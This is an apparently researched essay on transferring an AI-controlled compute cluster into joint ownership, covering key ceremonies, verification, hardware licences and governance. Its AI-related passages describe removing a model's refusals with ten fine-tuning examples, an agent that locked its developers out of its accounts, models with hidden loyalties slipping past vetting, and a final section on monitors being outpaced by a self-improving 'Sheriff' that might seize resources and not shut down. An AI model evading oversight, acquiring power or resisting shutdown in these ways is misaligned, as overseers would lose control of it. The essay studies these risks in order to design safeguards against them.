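Ending A's authority is enough only when the controller's power depends on others accepting its commands, as it does for a model that allocates machines, moves money or signs orders. A model that can find security holes, design a weapon or persuade voters is dangerous wherever it runs, and the new keys don't reduce those capabilities. Transferring such a model gives the other four access to it, but A still has it too. To avoid this, all five would need to have built the model jointly from the beginning.

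Even on the cluster, A can benefit from a copy of the weights if they are the ones actually running. It can privately test the model on millions of made-up queues to find out which job names, sizes and deadlines get the best slots, then submit its real jobs accordingly. The gateways cap each member's hours, which limits the damage, and since all five may have the new weights, A has no special advantage.

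A can also change the copy. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers compromised a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. Someone with an old copy could take an afternoon to undo refusals that a group of owners might have spent months agreeing on.

A would also have a stronger position in later disputes if it could leave and restart its old controller on rented machines the same week. The members agreed to the terms of the deal on the assumption that any member who leaves gives something up. If A would lose less by leaving, the others have more reason to take its threats to leave seriously.

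Hardware might be designed to refuse to run a stolen copy. Ansari describes a design by James Petrie in which thousands of small security blocks on a chip each hold an allowance that runs down as the chip works and needs a signed licence to refill. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100. No such chip exists. The licence would also cover computing in general, so an owner with a valid licence could run any model, including a stolen one. The design would not protect small models, because they run on ordinary computers.

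The fallback is a contract with a penalty large enough to offset the low chance of discovery. If the copy is worth 10 units to A and the chance of discovery is 20%, the penalty has to exceed 50 units for A to expect a loss from keeping it. That is more than the 44 units a year that A gets from the whole arrangement. Protecting whistle-blowers raises the chance of discovery, so a smaller penalty is enough.

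### Closing A's ways back in

A's other powers are easier to end, though each comes with a less obvious way back in.

| What A held | How A could get back in | What the five do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run a retained copy | Make every machine ignore commands that lack both gateways' signatures |
| Source code | Feed changes through its old code store or build server | Move the code to a new store, and load only programs whose hash four members have approved |
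| Administrator accounts | Ask for a password reset, or use a forgotten account | Reinstall the machines with new accounts only, and take over the recovery addresses first |
| Signing keys | Find a machine that still accepts an old key | Remove the old public keys everywhere, then try each old key on each machine |
| The building | Use a spare door key or a server's remote-management port | Change the locks, and move the ports to a network that the members control |
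| The staff | Ask a former colleague for a favour | Put sensitive work under two people from different members |

It is safer to wipe the machines than to ask A for a list of its accounts and delete them one by one. B can't tell whether the list is complete, and after several years A may not know either. Wiping removes every account, including any that everyone had forgotten. The members then reinstall the machines from software they have checked and create only the accounts that the five have agreed on, so they need to know only what they put in.

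Wiping a server doesn't remove all the old access. Most servers contain a small separate computer for remote management, which can restart the machine or reinstall its software even when the main system is off. It has its own passwords, which survive a new installation. Backups are also a risk, because if an engineer restores last year's system after a disk fails, last year's accounts and keys come back with it. The five keep A's old backups only for the job records, and nobody may start a machine from one.

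The order of the work matters for accounts with outside companies. Password reset links usually go by email, and whoever controls the internet domain controls the email. If the five changed every password but left the domain in A's name, A could redirect the mail and regain all the accounts the same day. So they transfer the domain first, then the mailboxes, then the accounts that send their reset links there. After that they end every open session, since a program that has already logged in may not need the new password.

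Suppliers can also restore A's access or use their own. The server manufacturer may have remote access for repairs, as Yutong had to the buses in Oslo. Its support desk also lists A's engineers as contacts, and an employee there might reset a password for an engineer whose voice they recognise. The new company therefore takes over each support contract, removes the old contacts, and turns on remote access only for repairs that members of two organisations watch.

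The staff are the least certain part, because some of A's engineers will keep running the cluster. The new company can employ them directly so that A no longer pays or promotes them, but it can't remove their loyalty to A. For that reason, none of them works alone.

### An agent that held its own passwords

In October 2024, the AI company Nous Research and Teleport, a team connected with the blockchain organisation Flashbots, tested how far such a lock-out can go. They ran an AI agent called tee_hee_he inside an enclave and set out to give it sole control of its own accounts. People had opened an email account and an account on the social network X. The program in the enclave then replaced the passwords with random ones that its developers never saw, and created the key to a cryptocurrency wallet. Outsiders could use attestation to check that the enclave was running the published program.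 The program was set to give the passwords back after seven days.

The developers had shut themselves out for a week, but other people still had considerable control. X could suspend the account or reset its password. The email provider could do the same to the mailbox, where X might send a reset link. Whoever housed the machine could switch it off, and everyone who relied on the attestation was trusting the chip's manufacturer. No company could reset the wallet, though, because a blockchain has no single operator, and for the same reason nobody could have helped if the key had been lost.

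Allen and colleagues warn that combining AI agents with this kind of technology could produce agents that nobody can stop. The five don't want their controller to hold sole power over anything, and their rules let any two of them halt it. They can borrow the experiment's method of replacing a password inside a checked machine, so that the person who opened the account no longer knows it.

They also face the same limit, since the domain registrar, email provider, bank and power supplier could still hand the cluster's accounts to someone else, and a key ceremony doesn't bind these companies. The five send each company a written instruction that only two named people from different members, acting together, may change or recover the account. If a company won't agree, they move their business elsewhere.

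## Who verifies the transfer, and when it is complete

The five have new machines, a gateway they wrote themselves, a retrained model and a set of keys that no one party controls. Different people checked each of these, and the members now have to decide whether these changes together amount to a transfer. The papers that pass title to the new company take effect only after that decision.

The best evidence on how to make such a transfer comes from 2016, when the US government gave up its oversight of the internet's naming system and published much of the paperwork. Arms control offers a few cases of rivals inspecting each other. The tools that use AI to check secrets exist only as proposals and a prototype, and nobody has tried the acceptance test that the five use at the end.

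### Six kinds of verifier

| Verifier | Independence | Skill and access | If it is wrong or corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member's own experts | Opposed to the other members, loyal to their own | As good as the member can afford; each team needs access to A's site | One member is misled |
| An auditor whom all five appoint | Depends on fees from all five | Can hire specialists; A has to admit only one team | All five are misled at once |
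| An international inspectorate | Answers to many states | Would know how to inspect sites; none exists for AI yet | Every state that relies on it is misled |
| A government institute | Answers to one government | Can employ strong technical staff and handle secrets | It may favour its own state |
| The public | Has no single employer | Sees only what the five publish | Anyone can point out the error |
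| AI systems | Depends on who trained them | Can read millions of documents; hard to tell how reliably | Every copy makes the same mistake |

B will trust its own engineer more than anyone else's, but other people may not trust that engineer. In Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, an interview with two policy researchers, Janet Egan recalls how China held up imports of Australian lobster in 2020, citing traces of metals. Australia replied that its own tests had found nothing wrong, which left one government's word against another's. If B's engineer reports that A can still access the controller, A can deny it unless the engineer describes a check that C can repeat.

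An inspectorate would be more convincing to outsiders, and the job may be small enough for one. Tim Fist, the other researcher, puts the world's stock of AI chips at about 20 million and estimates that 10,000 inspections a year would give 90% confidence that they are where they should be. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already does about 3,000 a year for nuclear material. But Egan points out that before the 1991 Gulf War the IAEA looked only at sites Iraq had declared, and so it missed a secret weapons programme. An auditor who checked only the accounts on A's list would likewise miss any that A had left off.

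A government institute could supply skills that the five lack. If A's government runs the institute, B to E have little reason to rely on it alone. Two institutes with different governments are better than one, though allied governments may miss the same problems. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) mention in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the American and British AI safety institutes have tested AI systems together.

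Experts in AI verification are so scarce that the ones the members hire may not be independent of one another. Fist says he has met nearly everyone who works on AI verification engineering, and that there are fewer than 50 of them. If five members each hire a specialist from a group that small, they may get five former colleagues who learned the same methods. Checking the cluster takes mostly ordinary security skills, which are much easier to find, so for that work the members can insist on people who have never worked together.

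### Who checks the checker

If an auditor checks A, someone has to check the auditor, and a second auditor would need checking too. In practice, this ends when the parties who would lose from a false result can repeat the check themselves. A could get a hidden key past a single auditor with one bribe, but to get it past the experts from B, C, D and E, it would have to corrupt all four, and each of them works for an organisation that the key would harm.

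Suppose A has kept a way in and each of the four experts has a 30% chance of missing it. If they work separately, the chance that all four miss it is 0.3⁴, or 0.81%, compared with 30% for a single, equally skilled auditor. A shared scanning tool would remove much of this advantage, as would a shared compiler. If there is a 10% chance that the tool can't detect this flaw, the chance that all four miss it rises to about 11%.

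Four experts also raise more false alarms than one. If each has a 10% chance of objecting wrongly, there is a 34% chance that at least one of them will. This would be a serious problem in a vote, because nobody can prove that a vote is mistaken, but the other experts can test an objection. The five therefore agree that an expert who objects must name the faulty item and describe a check that reveals the fault. Experts from two other members repeat the check. If they find nothing, the objection lapses until the objector can offer better evidence.

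Under this rule, a corrupt expert who approves everything does little harm as long as one honest colleague finds the flaw, and one who objects to everything can only cause delay.

### What an inspector may see

Overlapping checks let more people see the controller's secrets. An expert with full access could copy the weights, learn from the controller's job records what B's researchers are working on, or note where the cameras don't reach. Bucknall and colleagues warn of similar dangers when rival states cooperate on AI safety. One side might learn sensitive details of the other's technology, or plant a back door in equipment they build together.

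Arms control negotiators dealt with this by limiting what the instrument could reveal. Fist explains that the X-ray scanner outside the Soviet missile factory, for example, could measure a missile's diameter, which was enough to identify a banned type, without revealing the parts of the design that the Soviet Union wanted to keep secret. The Open Skies Treaty lets states fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the observed state may inspect the aircraft before takeoff to make sure it carries only the agreed sensors at the agreed resolution. It may also supply the aircraft itself, which protects its secrets better but gives the observers more reason to worry.

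The five copy both ideas. To check the weights, an expert compares hashes and never handles the file. To check the code, experts read it on a machine in the joint facility and bring no devices of their own. If B needs its own laptop for a test, A's engineers examine it before it enters the building, and it stays there until the members have wiped it together. Experts see job records only from the member that employs them.

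Some questions are too open-ended for these methods. B wants to know whether any of A's emails mention a copied file or a password that someone kept "just in case". A has four million emails and won't let B read them, because they are full of personnel matters and customers' business.

### Asking a model in a sealed environment

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose that a model could read the secrets and release only an answer of an agreed kind, an arrangement they call a trusted capable model environment. In their simplest case, two people want to know which of them is richer without revealing how much either has. They agree on a model, a prompt, the form of the inputs (whole numbers of a fixed size) and the permitted outputs ("first" or "second").

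Cryptographers solved this particular puzzle decades ago, but their methods become impractical for a task like reading emails. The environment would handle such tasks under three conditions:

- the model keeps nothing from one run to the next
- information can leave only by routes that everyone agreed on and can check
- the model is both honest and good enough for the job.

Shumailov and colleagues consider all of these only partly achievable at present. In 2025, for example, Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips had no mechanism to keep data in their memory confidential or guarantee that it was erased, so an operator would have had to isolate the machine and switch it off between runs.

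Restricting the output limits what a corrupt model could leak. If the environment gives one of m permitted answers to each of n questions, the answers can carry at most

n × log₂(m) bits

B's 20 yes-or-no questions could therefore reveal at most 20 bits about A's emails. A model would need 256 such answers to smuggle out a 256-bit key, whereas a free-text answer could contain the whole key in one line. The limit holds only if nothing else about the answers varies, such as their response time.

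Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a prototype that runs inside an enclave. It makes every answer take the same time by padding it to a fixed length. A run works like this:

1. The enclave hashes the model's weights and signs the hash.
2. It hashes each private input and signs that too, which fixes the input without disclosing it.
3. The model writes an answer. A second model looks for sensitive material in it and, if it finds any, has the answer rewritten.
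4. The enclave signs a record of the whole run.

The record for the answer in step 3 is

Sign(Hash(prompt, input record, model record, answer), random number)

where the random number comes from the verifier, as in ordinary attestation. A member or a regulator can then confirm that the agreed model produced this answer from the inputs that the parties had committed to. The signatures say nothing about whether the answer is right.

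Duddu and He tested models with 7 to 9 billion weights and report that they leaked a negligible amount. That result is weaker than it sounds. To count answers that gave a secret away in other words, the researchers used a judge model called Qwen3-8B, and the model that screened the answers was also Qwen3-8B. A hint too subtle for it would have passed the screen and then gone uncounted. (They counted word-for-word leaks by matching text, so those figures don't have this problem.)

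The prototype also relies on the makers of its chips, an Intel TDX processor and an Nvidia H100. Duddu and He exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing, from their threat model. Both chips are vulnerable to someone who can open the server, so A can't be the host. Shumailov and colleagues note that there is no settled practice for choosing a host. They suggest a neutral party that everyone trusts, but the five don't have one.

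Another difficulty is that vetting can be circular. The parties are supposed to vet the model for back doors before they use it, but if B wants to use a second model to check whether A's model has a hidden loyalty, somebody must first establish that the second model has none. Scher and Thiergart think an AI system trusted by both sides would be very useful for verifying treaties, but only if AI technology develops favourably.

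The five can reduce the circularity but not remove it. They list several open models published before anyone proposed the transfer, when nobody had a reason to train them to protect A. Because the models are open, A could privately test wordings until it found some that fool them. A therefore commits to a hash of its email archive before the members draw one of the models by lot. They run it at C's site. B also plants 60 invented emails that hint at a retained password. If the model flags all 60, B can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 5% of emails like those. Real conspirators may write more carefully than B did, so the model may miss more of their emails.

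A also chooses what goes into the archive, and the hash can't show that something is missing. If the model answered "yes", B would have good reason to investigate, but a "no" is only mildly reassuring.

### How the US government gave up the internet's naming system

The five can learn from a real handover. Before October 2016, three organisations handled each change to the root zone, the file at the top of the internet's naming system. ICANN processed the request. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, confirmed that ICANN had followed procedure and authorised the change, and Verisign then made it. NTIA called its role clerical, but it also awarded the contract under which ICANN did the work.

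In March 2014 NTIA announced that it would give up this role if the people and organisations that depended on the system could agree on a plan. NTIA's *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal Assessment Report* (2016) lists the conditions. The plan had to have broad support, preserve joint decision-making by companies, engineers, civil society and governments, keep the naming system secure and stable, meet its users' needs, and keep the internet open. NTIA also ruled out any plan that put governments in charge.

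These conditions are too vague to test directly, so NTIA and other US agencies turned them into detailed questions. For each part of the plan, they recorded an answer, a justification and citations. The planning took two years and more than 600 meetings and calls.

The users who had written the plan assessed the result themselves. NTIA also assessed it, with a working group that included the Department of Defense and the FBI, and hired experts on corporate governance to look for ways that a government or company could capture ICANN. The experts thought a takeover extremely unlikely. NTIA also found gaps, which it marked yellow and left for later. For example, nobody had yet set standards of conduct for the board of PTI, the new subsidiary that would operate the system.

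NTIA, the party giving up control, made the final decision. This is reasonable when the main worry is that the owner will hand over control carelessly, but it would be useless on the cluster, where B to E worry that A will withhold something.

The plan replaced NTIA's oversight with powers for the users. Five groups within ICANN can jointly overrule its board. Four groups must support recalling the whole board, and three must support removing one director. In either case, no more than one group may object. The groups can enforce such decisions in a California court. The users of the naming service can also replace PTI if it fails and other remedies don't work.

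### Testing the new system beside the old one

ICANN and Verisign built a copy of the root zone system that omitted NTIA's authorisation step and ran it beside the real one. ICANN announced in advance that the test would have to run for 90 consecutive days to pass, and that any unexplained difference between the two systems' files would restart the count. Verisign published comparisons every day.

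Verisign and ICANN's *Final Report on Parallel Testing of Post-Transition Root Zone Management System* (2016) covers 6 April to 5 July. Both systems processed the same 208 requests and produced identical files each time. If those requests were typical, we can be 95% confident that the systems would produce different files for fewer than about 1.4% of future requests.

The test showed that the system worked without NTIA. It showed less about misuse, because the requests were ordinary and the report describes no attempt to get an unauthorised change through. The two companies also assessed the test themselves, although the daily publication made a failure harder to hide. NTIA had found the plan satisfactory without waiting for the result, as IP-Watch's *NTIA ICANN Tick Another Box On Way To IANA Transition* (2016) reported on 9 June, but its authorisation step remained in place until the handover.

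### Late objections

According to The Daily Signal's *Government Blesses ICANN Transition*, three senators and a congressman who opposed the transfer argued that NTIA was breaking a law that barred it from spending money to relinquish its role during fiscal year 2016. NTIA's contract with ICANN was due to expire on 30 September, the last day of that fiscal year, but the critics also objected to the preparations.

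Others asked whether the government was giving away public property without permission from Congress. GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded on 12 September 2016 in *Department of Commerce--Property Implications of Proposed Transition of U.S. Government Oversight* that neither the naming system nor the root zone file was likely to be government property. The government owned some related property, but Next TV's *GAO* quotes the finding that the government would keep it.

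On 28 September, two days before the contract ran out, Arizona, Texas, Oklahoma and Nevada sued to block the transfer. In *Arizona AG Brnovich Leads Multi-State Coalition to Block Feds Internet Transfer* (2016), the Arizona Attorney General's Office objected to ceding oversight to an "unregulated" body and alleged violations of the First Amendment. According to ICANN's summary of the case, the states also feared that ICANN could harm or even delete .gov, the domain that American governments use. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to block the transfer on 30 September (*Order*, 2016). The judge found that the states had shown neither a substantial likelihood of winning nor a substantial threat of irreparable harm, as Murphy reported in *Judge says IANA transition suit unlikely to succeed* (2016). The states later withdrew the case, according to Domain Incite's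 *States drop IANA transition block lawsuit*.

To avoid arguing about ownership in the last week, the five publish the plan three months ahead and write to everyone who might have a claim on the cluster, including A's lenders and the research agency that paid for some of its machines. Anyone who wants to object has 60 days.

In a passage that Domain Mondo reproduces from the full report, NTIA's advisers also concede that someone could bribe ICANN's board, but add that this was already possible because NTIA had no "investigative machinery" for detecting it. The transfer could therefore hardly weaken protection against bribery. The five should likewise ask which checks A's management actually performed, so that they replace those and don't count checks that never existed as losses.

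### Outside checks on AI companies in 2026

AI companies have begun to accept outside checks, but for purposes other than verifying a transfer to joint ownership. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to this. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI had pledged to do the same. Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls and an external auditor. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and that the companies would be policing themselves.

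Neither arrangement is meant to certify a change of control. An evaluator inside a company, or an auditor of its internal controls, can report on how its managers use their power. B to E need to know that A's managers no longer have that power. Their verifier would have to test A's old keys and accounts, inspect the building and answer to all five members. It would also need the right to stop title from passing by withholding a certificate.

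### The acceptance test

The five members start with a 30-day parallel run, before they wipe the old machines and cancel A's keys. A's controller continues to run the cluster, while the new one receives the same queue and draws up timetables that no machine follows. Each member repeats the new controller's decisions on its own computer, and any unexplained difference between the original and a repetition restarts the 30 days. The root zone transfer used matching outputs as its test, but that wouldn't work here because the two models will often disagree for good reasons.

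They then switch the cluster over and assemble an evidence file.

| Claim | Evidence in the file | Who can repeat the check |
|---|---|---|
| The machines are sound | Inspection reports on the machines that the members didn't deploy, and photographs of the seals | Any member, on the remaining spares |
| The gateways run the agreed code | Source code, five matching hashes per gateway, and fresh attestations | Any member |
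| The model is the one they trained | Data, checkpoints, and the results of the name-swapping tests | Any member |
| The keys belong to the members | Video of the ceremony and the list of public keys | Anyone who has both |
| A's old access is gone | Results of trying each old key, and suppliers' written confirmations | Experts from two members together |
| The company will own the cluster | Title papers, licences and articles | Any member's lawyers |

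Some of these documents are too sensitive to publish, so the members hash them in a tree, a technique that Duddu and He use to cover many parties' results with one signature. They hash each document, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat until one hash remains, which they post on a public website. If the file has 64 documents, a member can later prove that one of them was in it by showing the document and six hashes, without revealing the other 63.

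The members mark each claim as proven, open or failed. A failed claim stops the process. An open claim needs a named person and a deadline, which NTIA's yellow items apparently lacked. The claim that A kept no copy of its old model will stay open permanently, because nobody can prove it. The members accept this in writing and rely on the penalty in the contract.

Next comes a drill in which A tries to act alone. Its engineers get a week and may use everything that A ever had.

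| What A tries | Required result |
|---|---|
| Send each machine a command signed with an old key | Every machine rejects it |
| Replace the model with only A's signature | Both gateways refuse |
| Restart a gateway with altered code | The other members see the wrong hash and withhold their weekly messages |
| Enter the locked room with only A's staff | The door stays shut |
| Ask the domain registrar or the server manufacturer to restore A's access | The company insists on a second named person from another member |
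| Cut the building's connection | The controller stops within a week |

A can pass this drill dishonestly by not trying its best method. If it has a secret way in, it gains by hiding it now and using it next year. The five therefore give the same passwords, plans and old keys to a team of outside attackers chosen by B to E. They also offer a personal reward to any engineer at A who reveals a way in. The reward can be less than the secret is worth to A, because only one of the people who know has to come forward. If three engineers know and each has an independent 30% chance of coming forward, the chance that the secret comes out is 66%.

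The last drill shows whether the others can act without A. Under the voting rules, any two of B, C, D and E can stop the controller, any three can restart it, and only all four together can change its rules. That makes six pairs, four trios and the full group, so the drill can test all 11. Each pair orders a stop and a trio restarts the machines, with two of the trios going twice. All four members then make a harmless change to the rules and reverse it. Finally, C, D and E restore a backup with their shares of the joint key. Engineers who have never worked for A do all the work from written instructions, while A's staff stay at home. If they get stuck because only A's chief engineer knows how to restart the storage system, A still has some control over the cluster. The members then repeat the drill once the instructions are complete.

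After both drills, the experts sign their findings, and all five members must sign the decision. The decision contains hashes of the evidence file, both gateway programs and the model, along with the list of open items and the time it takes effect. A's signature releases the title papers and confirms, under penalty, that A has disclosed every means of access it knows of. By signing, the other members commit to deliver the machines and payments they promised in return.

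A member that refuses to sign must point to a claim in the file and say what would settle it. The experts then have two weeks to try to settle it. If the member still refuses, it can withdraw with its own machines, and the rest decide whether to go on without it. If A refuses, it still has title, so it can take its cluster back and reinstall its own software, and everyone keeps what they had before the deal.

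The five set the transfer for nine o'clock on a Monday, when their engineers and lawyers are all at work. The company then becomes the cluster's owner, and A loses the right to run it as its own. A's staff continue their shift as operators under contract, and A has one vote in five.

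## Keeping joint control after the transfer

The members checked the controller as it stood on the Monday of the transfer, and A still runs the machines. Within a year, engineers will need to repair the gateways' software, and within a few years the members will want a better model. Keys will need replacing, and members may leave, merge or go bankrupt. Each change gives somebody a chance to take control, but refusing all changes would leave the cluster with known flaws.

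This kind of upkeep is well documented for the internet's root key. Most of the other evidence is theoretical: an analysis of update rules for chips that nobody has built, a forum essay about AI systems that check each other, and a paper on AI agents that nobody can override.

### Keys that outlive their plan

The root key's operators originally planned to replace it every three years. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, they signed with one key for eight years, until October 2026. Even the first change, due in 2017, came a year late. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) recounts that the operators postponed it to investigate after some resolvers (the computers that look up names) seemed not to have the new key. About 3.5% of the resolvers that report their keys still hold the original one, which the operators revoked in 2019. The five should therefore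 try A's old keys on every machine once a year, not only on the day of the transfer.

IANA now plans to create each new key soon after the previous change and publish it for about two years before using it. This way, the next key is already prepared if something goes wrong with the current one.

Sometimes the signature algorithm needs replacing as well. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) summarises a consultation on changing the root key's algorithm, where responses ranged from broad support to technical concerns. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) recommends signatures that quantum computers can't break. The five have to change algorithms while the old signatures are still secure, because they need four of those signatures to approve the change.

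### New shares and new members

To replace a member's voting key, the five only have to put a new public key on the gateways' list. The joint key that protects the backups is harder, because the members want to renew their shares without ever assembling the key. *Hash function based secret sharing scheme designs* (2011) describes a method that adds a random curve whose value at zero is 0. In the earlier toy example, the secret was 7 and the shares lay on the line 7 + 3x (modulo 11). Suppose the members add 4x:

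| | A (x = 1) | B (x = 2) | C (x = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Value of 4x | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| New share | 3 | 10 | 6 |

The new shares of A and B still give the secret, since 2 × 3 − 10 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. A thief who stole A's share last year and B's share this year would get 2 × 10 − 10 = 10 instead of 7.

The members can also pass the same key to a different group with a different threshold, as *Pivot* (2026) describes. For example, A and B could use their original shares to pass the key to four new members under a 3-of-4 rule.

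1. A and B multiply their shares by the usual multipliers. A gets 2 × 10 = 9 and B gets −1 × 2 = 9 (modulo 11), and these add up to 7.
2. Each hides its 9 in a new random curve. A picks 9 + x + 3x², B picks 9 + 4x + 2x², and both send every new member one point.
3. Each new member adds its two points. The totals are 6, 4, 1 and 8, which lie on 7 + 5x + 5x².

Any three new members can now use the key. The first three, for example, get 3 × 6 − 3 × 4 + 1 = 7. If A had started from 3 instead of 9, the new shares would still have been consistent with each other, but they would have produced a different key. Each old member must therefore prove that its curve starts from its real share.

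The old group needs enough members to meet its own threshold, so it has to act before too many leave. The old shares also still work together. If a departing member keeps its share, the others have to destroy theirs, or create a new key and re-encrypt the backups.

### Rules for changing the rules

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) analyses how states could update the rules that flexHEG chips would enforce on all of them. Each arrangement in the paper prevents one failure but makes another more likely.

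The starting rule is consensus, which means every member of a small group of major states or blocs must sign each update, so a majority can't turn the rules against any one member. But a new safety rule can't pass until the member least worried about the risk agrees, and a larger group is likely to include a member who is even less worried.

A supermajority rule stops a single state from blocking updates, but it lets the other states act together against one member. They could slow down a type of chip that one state mainly uses, or press a leading AI developer to share its technology. A state is safe from this only if it can block an update alone. Under a k-of-n rule, blocking takes n − k + 1 votes. (Aarne and Petrie write n − k, which is one too few.) Under the cluster's 4-of-5 rule, it takes two votes, so no member can protect itself alone.

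Owners might not install an approved update, so each version of the rules could expire, perhaps after three months. A chip whose rules had expired would lock until its owner installed the next version. This would prevent states from staying on old rules, but if they failed to agree on the next version, everyone's chips would lock. A state that had secretly disabled the mechanism on its own chips could refuse to sign any update and wait for its rivals' chips to lock.

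To prevent that, a majority, or even a single state, could have the power to extend the current version's lifetime. This would allow double signing, in which all the states approve a stricter version but a few of them secretly extend the old one and keep running it in some of their data centres. Chips there have no way to detect that a newer version exists. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder, but lets a smaller group block extensions. Chips could also attest to their version, but an owner might claim that the ones running the old version were lost in transit. A third remedy is to keep each signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and cannot sign two conflicting versions. Its details still need research.

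Another option is a baseline ruleset, a minimal set of rules that chips fall back on when an update expires. It would always allow computation on a small enough scale, which is why Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. Having this fallback makes a failed negotiation much less damaging. However, Petrie and Aarne warn that nobody could repair a flaw in the baseline without the users' cooperation. It is also difficult to decide how strict the baseline should be, because a generous one lets users escape the newer rules and a strict one gives them little protection.

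Rules about future rules could prevent a majority from abusing its power, for instance by forbidding updates that disadvantage a particular state. But it is hard to define "disadvantage" precisely enough for a chip to check. Such a rule would let harmful updates through if the definition were too narrow and block useful repairs if it were too broad.

A simpler arrangement of this kind is a ratchet, which allows the rules to become more permissive but never stricter. States can get roughly this effect by making updates voluntary, since users will install only the ones that give them more freedom. A ratchet prevents anyone from imposing abusive restrictions later, but it also prevents states from tightening the rules in response to a new danger. It makes most sense when the first rules are very strict, perhaps after a serious accident. Even then, better algorithms could eventually make dangerous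 computations small enough to fit under the original limits.

The five members already require a supermajority for changes and three messages for each weekly renewal. They add a baseline, a fixed rota stored on every machine that gives each member its guaranteed hours at set times. If the controller stops, the machines follow the rota, which accepts no updates, so the members lose flexibility rather than the whole cluster. The rota also affects later bargaining, because a member that is happy with its fixed hours has little reason to help restart the controller.

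Under the five members' existing rules, a member's guaranteed share can't be reduced without that member's signature. But this protection is part of the gateways' code, which any four members can change, so four members could delete it and then cut the fifth member's share. The members therefore require, in their articles, the consent of every member whose share, vote or protection a change would reduce. The gateways can't check whether new code complies with this requirement, so a court would have to enforce it.

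### Updates that nobody installs or nobody sees

An operator can decline a voluntary update. Voluntary updates are enough when the chips only report what they do, because the report includes the version of the rules, but not when the members rely on the new rules being applied. Even compulsory updates allow cheating, since one state could delay until the others had updated and then be the only one able to break the new rules.

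Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip should need a regularly renewed licence that specifies the oldest software version it may run. If licences last three months, an operator can still ignore an update for up to three months. Shorter licences reduce this delay but are more work for the operator. They also give the issuer more power, since a licence needed for all use is, as Petrie and colleagues point out, effectively a remote off-switch. The five get the same effect by adding a minimum version number to their weekly messages. If A does not install a repair, the gateways stop at the next renewal.

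Secret updates are harder to rule out. Members can prove that they signed an update by showing the signatures, but proving that they never signed one would require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds their private keys. So four members might approve a change without telling the fifth. To guard against this, the five make the gateways list every pending approval in their signed reports and wait two weeks before acting on it, unless all current members have signed. The fifth member then has time to object or go to court. A secret approval could still exist, but it would be of little use because the gateways have to disclose it before acting on it.

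### The operator who stays

A no longer owns the cluster, but its staff still replace the disks and answer the alarms. Long service under supervision can work. For example, IANA (2026) reported that the root key system had passed its sixteenth consecutive audit without an exception. However, how much a clean record reassures depends on how thorough the audits are, and A has four sources of influence that an audit of keys could miss.

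| Source of influence | What A could do with it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical custody | Open a machine under cover of a repair, or cut the power | Two people from different members at every repair, and a second site |
| Delay | Fix its allies' machines first, or wait months for a part | Deadlines, and the right to bring in another contractor |
| Staffing | Keep essential knowledge in the heads of loyal engineers | Written instructions, rotation, and a yearly drill without A's staff |
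| Information | Hide alarms, or present only the options it likes | Logs that go directly from the machines to every member |

A can most easily hide tampering during repairs, because they give it a good reason to open the case. Petrie and Aarne suggest reducing maintenance and setting strict procedures for the rest. The five members also keep every part that A removes, so that another can check whether it was really broken.

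Control of information may be the most valuable of the four. Suppose the members are voting on whether to buy more machines, and A shows them a forecast in which only its preferred supplier can meet demand. Nobody has broken a rule, but A has largely decided the vote. Access to the raw logs lets B make its own forecast. Each log entry includes a hash of the previous one, so if the other members already hold a recent hash, they can detect whether A has deleted an earlier entry.

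Full logs would also reveal what each member is researching. Petrie and Aarne discuss keeping logs locally, like an aeroplane's black box, or releasing them after a delay. The members exchange hashes of their logs every day and release the logs a month later, with job names removed. Old logs stay useful because new detection software may find cheating that earlier software missed. But logs record only what the machines measure, so they wouldn't include a conversation between A and a supplier.

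Rotating the operator catches some problems that the logs miss. If B's team takes over after two years, it will discover undocumented passwords and odd arrangements that A's engineers had stopped noticing or wanted to hide. But inexperienced staff make more mistakes, and every member eventually gets physical custody, so rotation has to be used in addition to the two-person rule.

A second site protects the members against losing the building. In the earlier example, A's machines were worth as much as those of B to E combined. If the five members keep the machines of B to E in B's building, about half the cluster survives when A cuts the power. The second site also needs its own gateways and model server, which the members buy and inspect as they did the first ones. The two sets of gateways could then issue conflicting commands, so each restart order carries a number, and the machines accept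 commands only from the gateways with the highest number the machines have received.

### A more capable successor

At some point the members will want to replace the model with a better one. *Trustworthy Computing* proposes a way for a group of AI systems to keep checking a system in the group that improves itself. A program called a Monitor reads that system's inner workings and watches for breaches of the group's rules. Each Monitor runs for a limited time and then hands over to a more capable one. This chain gives the system an unbroken record showing that it started out compliant and never changed itself in a way its Monitor couldn't understand.

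The short lifetimes are also meant to limit how far a program's understanding of its values drifts from what the programmers intended. The essay argues that the longer a program's task lasts, the further this understanding can drift.

The chain works only while the Monitors can keep up. The essay describes 20 systems of similar ability and notes that a discovery that made one of them a thousand times more efficient could defeat the scheme. The group creates the same problem deliberately when it uses the Sheriff, the program that has to outgrow a rogue system. The Sheriff might even persuade people to give it all the group's computing resources. Its short task is a reason to expect fewer mistakes, but the group cannot confirm that it will shut down afterwards.

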